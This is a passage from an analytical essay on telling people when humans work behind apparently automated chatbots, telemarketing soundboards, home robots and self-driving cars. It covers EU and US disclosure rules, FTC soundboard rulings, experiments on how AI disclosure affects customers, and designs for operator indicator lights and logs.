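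The guidelines are not binding, but they cover mixed services in more detail than the American laws do. A company can't avoid disclosure merely because a person could have reviewed the software's replies. When software and people both write to a customer, the company must disclose which replies come from AI, unless the people acting as the customer's main contacts properly reviewed and sent them. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The European Commission thinks riskier settings, such as complaints handling, will probably need periodic reminders. It also recommends reminders for voice systems when the AI's role changes. A company would therefore have good reason to tell a customer when software resumes a conversation after a worker leaves, but no equivalent duty to announce the worker's arrival.

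Article 50 also covers humanoid robots. It requires no notice if it is obvious that the interaction is artificial. Visible mechanical parts help make it obvious, but a company cannot rely on this exception if the robot may confuse children or other vulnerable people. A dinner guest can already see that a home robot is a machine, but not whether a person is controlling it remotely, and a label that says "AI system" could make the guest less likely to suspect that someone is.

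The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, comes closer to covering hidden workers. The bill would require a business that uses AI for customer service to say so at the start of each communication, and workers abroad to state their location. In both cases the customer could demand an immediate transfer to a person in the United States.

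If the bill had applied to Presto's drive-through system, it might have forced the company to disclose that a worker in the Philippines was entering the order, depending on whether someone who reads a driver's words but never speaks is "participating in the communication". A worker in Ohio could have stayed hidden, because the location rule does not apply when all the staff involved are in the United States. The bill requires these disclosures only at the beginning of a call, so it is unclear whether a handoff halfway through would require another.

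| Law or bill | Person behind an apparent machine | When control switches |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Not covered | No specific rule |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | Not covered | Software's role disclosed if the customer asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not covered | AI replies disclosed; reminders advised for voice systems |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (bill) | Workers abroad state their location | Notices required only at the beginning |

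The general laws against deception that applied to Nate and Presto therefore cover most cases in which a person is behind an apparent machine. Those laws seldom require a company to announce a handoff.

### People who talked through recordings

Telemarketing provides a precedent for deciding whether a conversation through a machine counts as human. With soundboard technology, a worker listens to the customer and replies by clicking on recorded clips, but can also break in to speak. The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains that one worker can conduct several calls at once this way. The industry said the technology made disclaimers more accurate and gave work to people whose accent or disability made them hard to understand by phone.

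Customers could not easily tell what they were talking to. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Soundboard Association v. FTC* noted that telemarketers only sometimes disclosed that a human was on the line. According to the National Law Review, one available clip said that the agent was a real person using audio clips. This was true, but a customer who heard it was unlikely to guess that the same person might be conducting other calls at the same time.

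Since September 2009, telemarketers have needed a customer's written agreement before making a sales call that delivers a prerecorded message. That month, FTC staff told Call Assistant, a soundboard company, that the rule did not cover its calls. The company had assured them that its agents heard every word and could interrupt any recording, so the staff regarded the calls as two-way conversations with a live person.

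The FTC then received complaints about irrelevant replies, calls that ended when customers asked questions, and workers who never spoke even when customers asked them to. In February 2016, industry representatives acknowledged that one worker often handled several calls at once. One representative told FTC staff that no call centre would use the technology if each worker could handle only one call at a time, because it would not be worth the cost.

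That November, the staff reversed their position for two reasons. First, the rule covered any sales call that delivered a prerecorded message, which these calls did. Second, the staff had accepted the clips in 2009 as a substitute for the worker's own voice, but nobody can hold several separate conversations at once with one voice.

The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued. It argued that the staff had in effect written a new rule without public consultation, and that the rule unlawfully restricted speech because it treated charity appeals to new donors differently from appeals to previous donors. A district court ruled for the FTC in 2017. A year later, the appeals court dismissed the case because a staff letter is not a final decision by the agency, so the association could not challenge it in this way. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019 (Mauro and Coyle, 2019,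 *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*).

The appeals court therefore never decided whether the staff had read the rule correctly. In practice the industry lost, because the FTC (2018) told marketers that its staff still considered soundboard calls robocalls.

Other authorities reached the same result under a separate law on unwanted calls. In 2019 a federal court in Oklahoma held that one company's soundboard calls required consent (National Consumer Law Center, *Yodel Petition Comments*). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, agreed in December 2020 (Mintz, *TCPA Regulatory Update*, 2021). In 2024 it extended the law to AI-generated voices, even when a live agent controls the voice (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024).

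This approach is practical when it is unclear whether a person or a machine is in control, because a regulator can judge the call by the voice the customer hears and does not have to establish who chose the words. But the rules require consent to the call, and a customer who consents may still not know that a person is listening. The FTC staff's point about divided attention also applies to operators who look after dozens of robots.

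### What people do when they know

Companies have a commercial reason not to tell customers that they are talking to software. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, and the researchers varied whether and when they learned that the caller was a bot, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. A bot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Identifying it before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. At those rates, for every 100 sales made by an unidentified bot, a bot identified at the start would make about 20 and an inexperienced worker 25.

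Customers who knew they were talking to software were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Later disclosure reduced the effect, but the information is of little use to a customer who has already decided to buy. The size of the effect is also good evidence that customers care who is calling, so they should be told at the start.

In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar drawback to telling people they are dealing with a machine. Almost 700 people played a repeated online game in which both sides could earn more by cooperating. Each played with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots that passed for human were better than real humans at persuading people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players knew they were bots, so some players earned less when told the truth.

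A label can change how people value words even when the source stays the same. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) labelled AI-written replies to emotional experiences as the work of either a person or AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive if they believed a person had written them. Those who suspected, without being told, that the supposed person had used AI gave lower ratings. A company can therefore benefit just by putting a worker's name on a draft that software wrote.

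Gnewuch and colleagues tested the effects of revealing the people behind an apparent chatbot, the reverse of experiments in which people take software for a person. Over two weeks in February 2019, a telecommunications company randomly divided 8,966 customers among four versions of "Lisa", which introduced itself as an automated chatbot. If the software's confidence in its interpretation of a message was below 95%, a worker could approve its suggested reply, edit it or write another. Workers stepped in during 60.8% of chats.

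One version of Lisa told customers at the start that, if it didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message". Another mentioned the colleague only when the software needed one. A third gave both notices, and the fourth gave neither and just asked the customer to wait while it looked for an answer.

Both kinds of notice led customers to write longer, fuller sentences, more as they would to a person. The chatbot could handle fewer of these messages, so the workers had more to do. A second experiment suggested that customers wanted to make a good impression on whoever might be reading. The increase in work would probably be smaller today, because current language models handle full sentences much better than the 2019 software, which matched messages to a list of expected requests.

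A smaller test by Gnewuch and colleagues is more useful for choosing between notices. They showed 120 people one of four versions of a video in which a customer asks about a high phone bill, and asked them how strongly they believed a human had been involved.

| Notice in the video | Average belief, from 1 (none) to 7 (strong) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.46 |
| At the start only | 3.76 |
| When a worker stepped in | 6.17 |
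| Both | 6.06 |

The general notice left viewers near the middle of the scale, with wide disagreement. The notice at the handoff left them with little doubt about whether a human or a machine was acting, and adding the general notice did not help further. The viewers were paid to watch, so busy customers might miss more. Still, the result fits the virtual-reality study described earlier, in which people kept believing the original controller was in control when nobody announced a change.

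Announcing a handover may also be good for business. Le, Sajtos and Kunz found that when companies clearly signalled handovers between human and digital staff, customers thought the service ran more smoothly and were more satisfied with it. The sales results therefore don't generalize to every kind of disclosure. Someone with a billing problem may be relieved to hear that a person has taken over, while someone who never asked for a sales call has an extra reason to hang up if the caller is a bot.

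### Notices, lights, records and questions

A robot maker could tell people about its human operators by giving a general notice that operators may take part, showing a live indicator of when they do, keeping a record that people can consult afterwards, or answering anyone who asks. Each design works poorly in at least one of three situations.

| Design | Blended control | Rapid switching | Emergency |
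|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | True, but says nothing about a given movement | Stays true | Already given |
| Live indicator | Needs a "shared" state | Flickers, or lags behind | Must not delay help |
| Record afterwards | Works if it holds both inputs | Works at any speed | No use at the time |
| Right to ask | Needs a longer answer than yes or no | Answer may be out of date | No time to ask |

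An indicator with only two states cannot represent blended control accurately. In the earlier example, where the robot averaged two safe paths and hit the glass, the operator's weight was 0.4, so a light that showed whichever party had the larger weight would have shown "software", even though the software's own path would have missed the glass. A third state for shared control would be accurate, but the light would never change during an evening in which the robot blended commands throughout.

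Two separate signals would be better than a single light. One could show that a person can see or hear through the robot, and the other that a person can move it. The guest could use the first to check whether anyone might be watching or listening, even if the operator never touched the controls. That signal would also change only when someone connected or disconnected, which happens less often than control switches between the person and the machine.

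The movement signal still has to work when control switches rapidly. Suppose an operator makes six 5-second corrections to a laundry robot in ten minutes. A light that was on only while the operator had control would be lit for 30 seconds in total, in flashes that someone across the room could easily miss. If the light stayed on for another 10 seconds after each correction, people would be more likely to see it, but it would be on for 90 seconds, three times as long as the operator was in control. That is acceptable for a warning, but anyone who wanted to know whether the operator or the robot broke a glass would still need the control log.

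In an emergency, announcing a human operator shouldn't delay the operator from taking control. If a robot is losing its grip on a pan of hot oil and spends three seconds announcing an operator who could save it, the pan may fall before the operator can act. The light should therefore come on at the moment the operator gains control, without waiting for anyone to acknowledge it, and the company can explain afterwards. The Senate's call-centre bill similarly exempts emergency services from its location rule. As drafted, it doesn't exempt them from saying that AI is in use, so someone calling about a gas leak might have to hear that first.

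A right to ask is easy to provide, and it works for guests who don't recognise the lights. Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI system is already expected to disclose its nature when someone asks. For a robot with remote operators, the answer should cover the recent past as well as the present, because "nobody is connected" could be true one second after the operator left. A better answer would be that someone connected at 8:40, moved the hand twice and left at 8:45. The software could take this from the control log, so the guest would not have to rely on the operator's honesty or memory.

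No single design covers every case, but for a home robot the presence light and the log would cover most of them. The general notice is still worth giving before a sale and before guests arrive, because people who have never heard that operators exist can't interpret the light or ask about an operator.

### What a turquoise lamp should show

SAE International already recommends turquoise lamps to show that a car is driving itself. People are unlikely to confuse the colour with brake lights, turn signals or emergency vehicle lights. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to use such lamps on cars with its automated driving system. One purpose of the lamps is to show police that a driver who is looking away from the road may be doing so legally.

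The lamps were designed for vehicles with a person in the driver's seat, and remote help complicates their meaning. The lamp should stay on while a remote worker only gives advice, because under SAE's definitions the software is still driving. Pedestrians gain little from knowing that someone is answering a question about a blocked lane, and the answer may arrive before they have worked out what a new signal means.

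When a person is driving the car remotely, leaving the lamp on would falsely signal that the car is driving itself. Switching it off would suggest that the driver is in the car, and a pedestrian might try to make eye contact with a driver who isn't there. A distinct pattern, such as a slow pulse, would be more accurate and would help a police officer in California decide whether to issue a notice of noncompliance.

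The hardest case is the worker who answers "yes" to "Is this light green?" and so sets the car moving. A steady lamp would be correct by definition, but it would hide that a person made the decision that mattered. Adding a third lamp pattern for influential advice is still probably a bad idea, because the company may not know how much an answer mattered until engineers have examined the log, and other road users need to know what the car will do next more than why.

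### Objections to telling people

Distraction is a serious objection to signals in cars, since a driver puzzling over a pulsing lamp is not watching the road. That is a reason to use few signals and to test them before making them compulsory. The objection is much weaker for a short message in a chat window or a small light in a living room, where little else needs attention.

Companies might also worry that people will harass operators once they know someone is there. The limited evidence from customer service suggests the opposite. Customers were curt with a sales bot they knew to be software, and wrote more carefully when they knew a person might read their messages. But people who seek help from a phone company are not representative of people who might kick a delivery robot at night. Stating a worker's location could also invite abuse from customers who resent foreign call centres. A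 presence light does not reveal the operator's name or location, and the company could let operators mute an abusive person.

The trade secrecy objection has some basis, because competitors could count public signals. If every car showed when a remote session was under way, and sessions took up 5% of driving time, someone who checked 400 cars at random moments could estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points. But companies could publish a fleet-wide average like this without much harm. The objection doesn't apply to a light inside a home, which only the people there can see.

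Critics of disclosure most often complain that nobody reads it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network whose terms included handing over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. For that reason, the Commission accepts neither disclosure that appears only in terms and conditions nor a general statement that a website's services use AI. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often.

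A light can fail in the same way. A robot maker might leave it on permanently, reasoning that an operator could connect at any time and that too much warning is legally safer than too little. Owners would soon ignore it, and a guest who asked what it meant would learn only that someone might be watching.
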